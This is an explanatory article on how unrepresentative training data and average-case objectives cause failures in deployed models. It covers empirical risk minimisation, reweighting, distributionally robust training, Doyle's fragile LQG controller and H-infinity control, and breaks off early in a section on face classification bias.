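# Unrepresentative training data and average-case objectives as causes of failure in deployed machine learning models

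## Average error, unrepresentative data and worst-case training

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A model that reads chest X-rays, for instance, begins as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers step by step until the formula's output agrees with radiologists' diagnoses of a collection of old scans. The finished model therefore depends on which scans were collected and which score the procedure optimized, and either can make it fail in use. The collection may hold few or no cases of a kind that the model will later be used on. The score is nearly always an average, so it can be good even when the model does badly on everything rare.

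A model's *training distribution* is the mix of cases it learns from, and its *deployment distribution* is the mix it is used on. Any difference between the two is *distribution shift*. Researchers have tried to address this shift by gathering different data and by training models for the worst case instead of the average one, but they disagree about how much each approach can help.

### Minimising the average

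Most training follows a principle with the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. From the family $\mathcal F$ of models under consideration, ERM chooses the one with the lowest mean loss:

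$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Developers care about the *risk*, which is a model's expected loss on fresh cases from the deployment distribution $P$: $R_P(f) = \mathbb E_{P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. If the training examples are independent draws from $P$, then by the law of large numbers a model's mean loss over them approaches its risk as $n$ grows. With enough examples for the size of the model family, the two are close for all its models at once, so the model with the lowest training mean also has nearly the lowest risk. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) state in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that this depends on the training data coming from the same distribution as the test data. If the distributions differ and nothing is assumed about how they are related, a low training loss implies nothing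 about the loss in deployment.

Developers usually test the model on a part of their collection that they set aside, but this doesn't reveal the problem either, because it only measures performance on the training distribution again. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University point out that detecting a shift requires comparing different data sets.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write population risk as a weighted sum, $R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$, where $\gamma_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $R_g$ is the risk within it. A group with a small share can therefore have a very high risk without raising the sum much.

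Suppose that 95% of the training data come from group A and 5% from group B. Model 1 errs on 2% of A and 40% of B. Model 2 errs on 5% of A and 10% of B. Over the training data model 1 errs 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9% of the time and model 2 errs 5.25% of the time, so ERM selects model 1. The comparison changes with the share of B in deployment:

| Share of group B | Average error, model 1 | Average error, model 2 |
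|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 5.25% |
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 50% | 21% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

Model 1 is 3 points better on A and model 2 is 30 points better on B. If B makes up a share $p$ of cases, model 2 is better on average when $30p > 3(1-p)$, or when B makes up more than 1/11 of cases.

These numbers could reflect two different failures. If half of the system's users belong to group B, the data misrepresent the users, and an average over the right mix would have selected model 2. If B makes up 5% of users, the data are accurate and ERM has worked as intended, but four in ten members of B still get a wrong answer. Adjusting the data to match the user population would not help them, because it already matches.

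### What can change between training and use

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model that predicts house prices from floor area and location is fitted to sales of city flats and then used for farmhouses. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, the shift does damage because most models only approximate the relation in the region where they had data. If a straight line is used to approximate a curve, for instance, the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the inputs cover.

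In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes, but the kind of input that goes with it stays the same. Influenza produces the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people with a cough have it, so a symptom checker fitted to winter patients will diagnose it too often in summer. In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and answers changes. Google Flu Trends estimated the prevalence of influenza from search-engine activity but eventually stopped working, according to the notes because the relation between the number of searches and the number of sick people had changed.

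Finally, in a *subpopulation shift*, the kinds of cases stay the same but their proportions change, as when a school adopts a speech recogniser trained mostly on adult voices. The example of groups A and B is another. The categories overlap in practice, since children differ from adults both in how they sound and what they say.

A change in proportions does the most harm when a model depends on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. The same notes describe a student project that classified microscope images of biopsy tissue as healthy or diseased. The classifier did very well in cross-validation but failed on new images. The pathologists had photographed the two sets of samples separately, lighting the healthy tissue from the left and the diseased tissue from the right, and the classifier had learned to detect the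 direction of the light.

Average-case training does not discourage a model from using such a link, because using it lowers the mean loss. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that flags toxic online comments. In the training data, comments that mention certain races or religions are toxic more often than others, so a model fitted by ERM associates the mention with toxicity and wrongly flags harmless comments that contain it. The paper defines a group as a combination of the label and the misleading attribute ("harmless, mentions a religion") and scores a model by its error on the group where it does worst. One minus that error is the model's *worst-group accuracy*. Model 1 has an average accuracy of 96.1% on the training mix of groups A and B, but a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

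### Proportion and coverage

The obvious way to fix a mismatch is to collect *representative data*, in which cases occur in the same proportions as in deployment. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines representativeness by similar proportions, but notes that nobody can show, even in principle, that a sample matches a population whose distribution is unknown.

Training data may contain too few examples of a rare case even if it matches the deployment population exactly. If one scan in 1,000 shows a certain rare tumour, a collection of 1,000 scans in exact proportion contains one example of it, and a random draw of 1,000 scans contains none about 37% of the time. A model can't learn much about the tumour from one example or none, whatever the training procedure. *Coverage* is separate from matching proportions, and means that each kind of case occurs often enough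 for a model to learn it, whatever its share of the data.

Researchers use the word "representative" both for a sample that matches the population's proportions, a miniature, and for one that includes every kind of case, which is called coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) draw this distinction in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Of 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, they found 66 that appealed to coverage and 15 that appealed to the miniature. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) also reports that the word is used for data that contain enough examples of every relevant group. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's guidance for safety engineers, *Sufficiency of training data*, asks for data that are representative of the operating environment and that also cover all operating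 scenarios. These demands conflict when the size of the dataset is fixed, because each extra rare case replaces a common one and moves the sample's averages away from the population's.

One might expect data in exact proportion to give at least the lowest average error. Rolf and colleagues show that this need not be so. They model the risk in group $g$ as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

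where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ the number from all groups together. The first term falls as the group's own examples accumulate, the middle term falls with data from anyone, and $\delta_g$ is error that no amount of data removes. Minimising the population average under this model gives each group a share of the training set proportional to $(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$. If the groups have equal $\sigma_g$ and $p = 1$, a group that makes up 5% of the population should fill about 19% of the training set; with $p = 0.5$ it should fill about 12%. The reason is diminishing returns: another example from a group with few examples lowers its risk by more than another example from a large group lowers that group's, by enough to outweigh the small group's lower weight in the average.

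The exact percentages are not very reliable. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to five datasets, it followed the overall trends, but the parameters were unstable and the exponent $p$ differed between groups, although the derivation assumes a single value.

### Reweighting when the deployment mix is known

A developer who cannot collect new data, but who knows what deployment looks like, can change how much each old example counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by

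$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{training}}(x,y)}$$

so that cases which are rarer in the data than in use gain weight and over-represented cases lose it. If groups A and B will occur equally often in deployment, each example from B gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each example from A a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted average errors on the old training data then come to 21% and 7.5%, and minimising them selects model 2. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the weighted training risk equals the deployment risk for every model, provided that the training distribution includes every kind of case that deployment includes.

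Weighting makes the estimate noisier. In a training set of 1,000, the 50 examples from B now carry half the total weight, and the standard formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives an effective sample size of 190. The effective size falls further when the two distributions barely overlap. *Mandoline* (2021) describes a case in which very few training examples fall inside the target distribution and receive very high weights, which shrinks the effective sample.

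The numerator of the weight is the larger obstacle because it requires knowing the deployment distribution. Practical methods estimate the ratio from a sample of deployment cases, and Fang and colleagues assume that a small labelled sample is available. Recent work has reduced the information needed, but *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) still uses a small set of examples from the test distribution, 10 to 100 in its experiments. A company that sells a model to hospitals it has not yet visited has no such sample.

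Weighting also cannot help where the training data have no cases, because there is nothing to multiply. The weighted risk leaves out the loss on the missing cases, and Fang and colleagues prove that it falls below the true deployment risk for every model. In their example, points are spread over four squares of a grid, but the training data come only from the two squares on the left. A classifier trained with importance weights did well on all four squares in one version of the task and failed completely in another. Their method identifies the deployment examples that lie outside the training data and adds them directly to the training set.

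### Training for the worst case

If nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance, a developer can still name a range of distributions and ask for the model that does best under the least favourable of them. This is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO):

$$\hat f_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal U} \; \mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The range $\mathcal U$ is the *uncertainty set*. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that one can read the formula as importance weighting without a known target. The inner maximum selects the weights allowed by $\mathcal U$ under which the model performs worst. The trained model therefore depends on what the developer includes in the set.

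With predefined groups, $\mathcal U$ can contain every mixture of them. A weighted average never exceeds its largest component, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and the objective reduces to that group's loss. Researchers call this *group DRO*. It selects model 2, whose worst-group error is 10%, over model 1, whose worst-group error is 40%. Training with it requires a group label for every training example, which Liu and colleagues describe as often expensive.

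Another choice needs no groups. It takes in every distribution within a fixed distance $\rho$ of the training data, where a *divergence* measures the distance, and the resulting set is a *divergence ball*:

$$\mathcal U = \{Q : D_f(Q \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho\}, \qquad D_f(Q\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb E_{P_0}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP_0}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_0$ is the training distribution, $dQ/dP_0$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the frequency of a case, and $f$ is a convex function that penalises factors far from 1. For the chi-squared divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$. With this divergence, a ball needs a radius of about 0.018 to contain the mixture with 1/11 of group B, and about 2.13 to contain the mixture with equal shares. The choice of radius is therefore important, and Duchi and Namkoong give no general rule for making it. One of their heuristics is to split the training data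 by outcome value, hold out part of each subset, and choose the setting whose worst performance across the held-out parts is best.

A developer may instead choose the minimum share $\alpha$ of the training distribution that a subpopulation must make up to be protected. The uncertainty set then contains every subpopulation at least that large, named or not. The worst-case loss over this set is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that equals the mean loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of cases with the highest loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it concentrates on the hardest cases.

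CVaR has the advantage of needing no group labels. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of the smallest group, CVaR is at least as high as the worst group's loss, so a low CVaR guarantees that the model does well on every group. But the bound can be very loose. If $\alpha$ is 5% and each error counts as a loss of 1, model 1 has a CVaR of 78%, because all its errors, 3.9% of cases, fall within its worst 5%. Model 2 errs on 5.25% of cases, so its worst 5% are all errors and its CVaR is 100%. Choosing the lower CVaR therefore selects model 1, the model that fails group B. Developers normally train with a loss that grades mistakes by severity, which can reverse the ranking, but the hardest cases are not guaranteed to be the ones from group B. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues found that CVaR training performed much worse than a method that trains one model by ERM, gives extra weight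 to the examples it got wrong, and trains again.

Like importance weighting, divergence balls and CVaR only reweight cases in the data, so they can't account for cases the data lack. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, can include cases that never occurred in training. Duchi and Namkoong note that this makes the optimisation much harder to compute, except in restricted settings.

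Robust training sacrifices some average performance, and a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong shows when this is worthwhile. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples, then tested them as the true rule was rotated further from the one that generated the training data. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest mean loss and the most robust model had the highest. Large rotations reversed this order. In a regression task where a different rule applied to about 5% of cases, the robust models had lower losses at the 90th percentile than ERM but a slightly higher mean loss.

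### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

DRO as defined so far compares raw losses, and a raw loss mixes avoidable error with error that no model could avoid. *Regret* separates them. It is the amount by which a model falls short of the best result attainable in the same situation:

$$\text{Regret}_P(f) = R_P(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal F} R_P(f')$$

Suppose now that group B's cases are so ambiguous that no model errs on fewer than 35% of them, while the lowest attainable error on A is 2%. Model 1 errs on 2% of A and 40% of B, so its regret is 0 points on A and 5 on B. A third model errs on 20% of A and 37% of B, so its regret is 18 points on A and 2 on B. The third model has the lower maximum loss (37% against 40%), but model 1 has the lower maximum regret (5 points against 18). Minimising the worst loss would raise the error on A by 18 points to lower the error on B by 3, even though most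 of B's errors are unavoidable.

Agarwal and Zhang prove with an example that this can happen. One distribution always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, because the noisy distribution has the larger loss under either guess and 0.6 does slightly better there (0.26 against 0.29). Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, whose loss is 0.03 higher than that of 0.6 on the noisy distribution but 0.21 lower on the other. They propose regret as the better objective for shifts of this kind, and similar reasoning appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

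Agarwal and Zhang also construct an example in which minimizing worst-case regret fails. The best attainable losses on two distributions are 0 and 0.4. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and another has losses of 0.5 + ε and 0.4, where ε is tiny. Their worst regrets are 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, so the regret criterion picks the first model, accepting a loss of 0.9 on the second distribution to gain ε on the first. Worst-case loss would pick the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Regret also requires an estimate of the best attainable loss under every distribution in the set, and a bad estimate can make a neglected group look like a noisy one.

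### Changing the objective or changing the data

Some results appear to support the claim that robust objectives justify the loss in average accuracy. Across four image and text datasets with spurious correlations, the retraining method of Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the worst group occurs in deployment and how much harm errors on that group cause, and the benchmark doesn't include either figure.

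The other claim is that better data make robust objectives unnecessary. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Rolf and colleagues, who varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set and compared ERM with importance weighting and, on two image tasks, with group DRO. Importance weighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent, and their advantage over ERM shrank as the shares approached the best allocation. This suggests that part of their value is in compensating for a badly composed training set. However, the best composition is hard to find. When Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to plan a collection of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten repetitions.

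The dispute depends on why model 1 and model 2 trade errors on A against errors on B. If the cause is too few examples from B, adding more may let ERM find a model that errs on 2% of A and 10% of B, and nobody has to choose between them. If no model in the family can achieve both error rates, more data won't remove the conflict, and someone has to decide which errors matter more.

More data from a group does not always help that group, either. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models on sets of constant size, varying a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning set included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning set had contained none. The researchers attribute the difference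 to how distinctly a model already represents the subgroups internally, which correlated with its sensitivity to their shares. However, the starting models had already trained on a random part of the same dataset, so they could have seen examples of a subgroup even when its share in fine-tuning was 0%.

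## An optimal controller that fails when its model is slightly wrong

In the 1970s, control engineers found limits of average-case objectives in systems simple enough that they could calculate the failure exactly. A *controller* is a rule that repeatedly measures a system and adjusts an input to keep the system in a desired state, as a thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. Engineers call the system the *plant*, and they call the arrangement *feedback* because each adjustment changes the next measurement. To design a controller, they write equations for the plant and choose the rule that works best on those equations. The equations have the same role as training data in machine learning, and the real plant always differs from them a little.

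*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes two design studies in which this difference mattered. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an optimal controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a recommendation to modify the results of "pure" theory by common sense.

### The average that the optimal controller minimises

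Both studies used *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. The model of the plant is linear:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant (for a pendulum on a cart, the positions and speeds of both), $u_t$ is the input that the controller chooses, and $y_t$ is what the sensors report. The process noise $w_t$ stands for outside disturbances such as gusts of wind, and $v_t$ is sensor noise. Both are Gaussian. The controller minimises an expected quadratic cost:

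$$J = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right]$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty on deviations, and $R$ sets the penalty on control effort. The expectation averages only over the noise, and the formula treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as exactly known.

The optimal controller has two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state by running the model alongside the plant and correcting the estimate with each new measurement. A regulator then multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix to get the input. By the separation principle, engineers can calculate the two parts separately and then combine them. If the sensors measure the whole state without noise, the filter is unnecessary, and the controller is a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR).

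### Margins and the guarantee for full measurement

A loop is stable if small deviations die out and unstable if they grow. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the plant's response to its input can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. For example, a motor that pushes 10% harder than rated has a gain of 1.1 times nominal. The *phase margin* is how much the timing of an oscillation can shift on its way round the loop without making the loop unstable, measured in degrees of a full cycle.

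Safonov and Fan recount that researchers at MIT proved in 1975 and 1976 that LQR has large margins, whatever the plant. The gain can fall by half or rise without limit, and the phase can shift by up to 60 degrees either way. For a plant with one input, the reason is geometric. Let the complex number $G(\omega)$ describe how much the loop amplifies and shifts a signal of frequency $\omega$ in one trip round. An oscillation sustains itself if $G(\omega) = -1$. The equations that define the regulator imply

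$$|1 + G(\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency,}$$

so $G$ never enters the circle of radius 1 around the point $-1$. If the plant's gain changes by a factor $m$, the loop reaches the dangerous value only where $G(\omega) = -1/m$. For every $m$ above ½ that point lies inside the circle, so the loop stays stable. The same circle gives the phase margin, because a number of size 1 that is at least 1 away from $-1$ differs from it in angle by at least 60 degrees.

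The guarantee covers only a particular kind of error. *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* (Holmberg) discusses an example in which an LQR design has an arbitrarily small margin against variations in the plant itself. The guarantee is also limited to continuous time. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time plant for which the upper gain margin of LQR shrinks towards zero.

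### Doyle's counterexample

Full measurement is rare, so engineers wanted to know whether the guarantee survives when a Kalman filter supplies the state. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered with an abstract of three words: "There are none." His plant has two states:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Left alone, both states grow exponentially. The sensor measures only the first, and the input pushes only the second. The cost to minimise is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, the process noise has intensity $\sigma$ and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by $-f$, and the filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between the measurement and its prediction, where

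$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Now let the real plant respond to $m$ times the input while the filter still calculates with 1. The loop has two real and two estimated states, so a polynomial of degree four determines whether deviations grow. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive, and two of them depend on $m$: $d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)df$ and $1 + (1-m)df$. Rearranging gives

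$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

The stable range of gains can therefore be no wider than this:

| $q$ and $\sigma$ | $f$ and $d$ | Lower limit on gain | Upper limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.875 | 1.0625 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.9902 | 1.0001 |

In the last row, a plant that responds 0.01% more strongly than the model is at the edge of instability. No choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ allows an increase of more than 6.25%.

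The filter causes the problem because it computes its estimates from the modelled effect of the input. When the real effect differs, the estimation error depends on the input, which in turn depends on the estimate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) shows this algebraically. With an exact model, the loop's behaviour separates into the regulator's and the filter's, and both are stable. A model error couples them, so the loop may be unstable even if each part is stable on its own.

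It is a matter of judgement how typical the example is. The MIT lecture includes an LQG design for a cart with an inverted pendulum that is stable at the nominal gain but unstable if the gain changes by a tiny amount in either direction. The lecture calls this an extreme case and says a lack of robustness "is not always an issue". Lee and colleagues call their version of Doyle's plant contrived, though they note similar sensitivity in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Doyle pointed out that plants that are stable without control can also have vanishingly small stability margins.

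### A learned policy with the same weakness

Doyle's controller came from equations, but a learning procedure that minimises the same cost should approach the same controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by turning the example into a reinforcement learning problem, with the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. They converted the plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds and used a policy with four adjustable numbers. The learning procedure tried 100,000 random settings of these numbers and kept the one with the highest reward.

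| Controller | Cost | Stable range of gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | ±0.070° |
| Random search | 148,900 | 0.9626 to 1.0059 | ±0.396° |

The learned policy performs 8% worse than the optimal controller on the control objective and is nearly as fragile. Either controller becomes unstable on a plant 1% stronger than the training plant. More search would not help, because with enough samples random search converges to the optimal controller, which is stable on an even narrower range of plants. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that a policy trained in a simulator could therefore become unstable on the real machine, as could a policy trained on one robot when it is used on others of the same type.

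The experiment tests the objective more than it tests any practical learning method. The search box contained the known optimum, and Venkataraman and Seiler calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

As a remedy, they varied the plant during training. They multiplied the input by $1+\delta$, with $\delta$ drawn at random between $-b$ and $b$, and averaged the reward over these draws as well as the noise. They ran 100 searches at each of six levels of $b$, from 0 to 50%. They measured the result with the *disk margin* $m_d$. The loop tolerates every combined change of gain and phase inside a disk whose diameter runs from $1/m_d$ to $m_d$, so a value of 1 means it tolerates no change.

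Both the disk margin and the cost rise as $b$ increases. The margin starts just above 1 on a plot whose axis ends at 1.6, while the optimal LQG controller stays at 1.0007. The cost starts near the optimum, and its axis ends at 3.5 million, about 25 times the optimal cost. Robustness added much less to the cost in the second example, a simplified flexible aircraft that is stable without control. There the optimal cost is 0.0072 and the cost axis ends at 0.013, less than twice as much, while the margin axis extends to 2.5.

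This training still minimises an average, but over many plants instead of one. It can protect against rare plants because an unstable loop has an infinite long-run cost, so the average is finite only if the controller stabilises practically every plant in the range. In the earlier example with groups A and B, by contrast, a 40% error rate on B barely raised the average because each error counted for at most 1.

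### Why more noise does not help

Venkataraman and Seiler report that the margins in Doyle's example shrink as the process noise grows, so a designer can't get the same protection by assuming stronger disturbances. In the formulas above, raising $\sigma$ raises $d$, which reduces the room above the nominal gain, $1/(df)$. Doyle noted that engineers had often made this adjustment, along with lowering the penalty on control effort, because they believed it made designs less sensitive.

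Process noise enters from outside the loop, and its size doesn't depend on what the controller does. It can make a stable linear loop perform worse but can't make it unstable. The effect of an error in the gain scales with the controller's own action, and it returns through the sensor to affect the next action. A controller can therefore handle random disturbances very well and still fail when the plant responds slightly more strongly than expected.

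Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which can help if the designer puts the noise in the right place. In his example the noise pushes both states together, whereas a gain error acts only on the second state, through the input. If the designer assumes noise that enters only at the input, with $q = 1$, the stable range of gains widens from 0.91–1.08 at an intensity of 1 to 0.47–167 at an intensity of $10^{12}$. With Doyle's original noise pattern, the same increase in intensity lowers the upper limit from 1.06 to almost exactly 1. Adding fictitious noise also means that the filter is no longer optimal for the plant's actual noise.

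### Replacing the average with a worst case

*H-infinity control* changes the objective itself. Collect the deviations and control effort, weighted as in the LQG cost, into one signal $z$. The designer then chooses the controller $K$ that minimises the largest possible ratio of the energy in $z$ to the energy in the disturbance $w$:

$$\min_K \; \max_{w \neq 0} \; \frac{\sum_t \|z_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}$$

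The square root of this ratio is the loop's worst-case gain, or *H-infinity norm*, which is the height of the highest peak in its frequency response. LQG instead minimises the total response to noise that contains all frequencies equally, so a sharp peak at one frequency adds little to that total.

The norm matters for model error because of the *small-gain theorem*, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) applies to the gap between a simulator and a real plant. The mismatch acts as an extra component $\Delta$ that feeds signals back into the loop. If the rest of the loop amplifies signals by less than $\gamma$ and $\Delta$ amplifies them by at most $1/\gamma$, every signal shrinks on each pass and the loop stays stable. The mismatches with gain at most $1/\gamma$ form the uncertainty set. In Venkataraman and Seiler's example, a gain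 error of about 0.07% destabilises the optimal controller, so the rest of the loop must amplify the signals from that error by a factor of about 1,400 or more in the worst case.

Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, concedes that worst-case noise is an odd thing to design for. It assumes an adversary who concentrates every disturbance at the loop's most sensitive frequency, while most real disturbances are spread over many frequencies. He explains that engineers accepted the assumption because it let them treat noise and model error with a single measure, and that they developed the method mainly to protect against model error.

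The usual criticism of worst-case controllers is that they are conservative and give up performance in ordinary conditions. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, grants this but argues that worst-case design requires less knowledge. An engineer may be able to promise that a drone will not crash in gusts below 35 mph without knowing how often gusts of each strength occur, whereas calculating an expected cost requires that whole distribution.

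Much of the conservatism comes from guarding against a larger set of errors than necessary. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, gives an example with several coupled loops. The system tolerates errors up to size 2 if the only possible error is one common factor on all the loops, but only up to 0.004 if errors can also mix signals between loops in any way. Doyle developed the *structured singular value* to calculate the tolerance for sets between these two, so that a designer who knows which errors are plausible need not guard against the others.

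### Learned controllers and learned models

Recent work has asked what happens when the controller's designer must learn the plant from data. Lee and colleagues derive a limit that applies to any method that turns recorded data into a linear controller. For a large enough number of recordings $N$, the expected cost above the optimum, at the least favourable plant near the one in question, is at least

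$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H F^{-1}\right)$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer's estimates are wrong and $F$ measures how much the data reveal about them. In their version of Doyle's plant, the price of control effort and the variance of the sensor noise both equal a number $r$. As $r$ falls, $H$ grows in proportion to $r^{-3/2}$ while $F$ settles at a constant. Making $r$ 100 times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as much data to reach the same excess cost, although the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes.

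They also show that fitting a model and then treating it as exact reaches the best possible rate as data accumulate. This favours average-case design, but only if the family of models contains the real plant. When Lee and colleagues fixed one entry of $B$ at a value that was wrong by $\varepsilon$, the excess cost approached a multiple of $\varepsilon^2 H$, which more data cannot remove. Poor coverage is also a problem, because recordings made while a near-optimal controller runs the plant may contain no information about the quantities that the design depends on, unless someone deliberately adds variation to the input.

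*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust control with domain randomisation, which trains a controller on the average over randomly varied plants, for plants with full measurement. Domain randomisation matches the best rate when there is a lot of data. The bound for robust control is worse, and the paper conjectures that conservatism makes the gap unavoidable. But robust control needs less data to start working, because it can stabilise the plant from a rough estimate. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adds an algorithm for domain randomisation that keeps the loop stable at every step of training.

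Neural network controllers show similar failures outside linear theory. *React to Surprises* (2025) trained controllers to balance a pole whose mass could vary. An ordinary network with memory did well over most of the range but became unstable when the pole was light. A network whose structure guarantees stability did well at every mass and outperformed an LQG controller designed for the nominal mass. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a controller trained on a linear model of a pendulum also kept the pendulum balanced in a more detailed model, but pushed the cart past its 0.2-metre limit.

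Some results are more encouraging. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) finds that training quickly raises a small stability margin. However, its plant has a single, fully measured state, and the margin measures how fast deviations die out in the nominal plant, which is weak evidence that the controller tolerates errors in the model. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) goes further by certifying a region of starting positions from which a pendulum stays stable for every input error up to a stated fraction of the input.

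Recht argues in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that Doyle's example should make people wary of building AI on optimisation, since minimising cost alone yields fragile designs. The example supports a narrower lesson for learned models, which is that low expected loss on one distribution does not guarantee tolerance of small departures from it. Training with random variation helps only if the variation resembles the departures that occur. A classifier that labels separate images would not show the same violent instability, because its output does not become its next input. Systems that act on the results of their own actions may well show it.

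Margins are harder to calculate for a machine learning model. Doyle could work out the tolerable range of gains before anyone built the plant, because he had its equations and had specified which quantity might be wrong. The developer of a face recognition system has no equations for how next year's photographs will differ from the training set, and can only test the system on photographs that someone has collected.

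## Face recognition and the people missing from its training photographs

By 2017, the photographs researchers had collected to test face software showed mostly light-skinned people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled two public test sets by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4%, respectively. Software that was wrong about every darker-skinned woman and right about everyone else would have scored 95.6% on IJB-A and 92.6% on Adience.

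Buolamwini and Gebru studied *face classification*, in which software assigns a photograph to one of a few fixed categories, in this case male or female. *Face recognition* instead compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that many people cite the gender results as evidence against face recognition. They measured recognition errors in their own study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.

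### Guessing gender

For their test set, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations lay towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They designed the set to cover all four combinations of skin type and gender, with about 270 people in the smallest group, rather than to mirror the users of any product.

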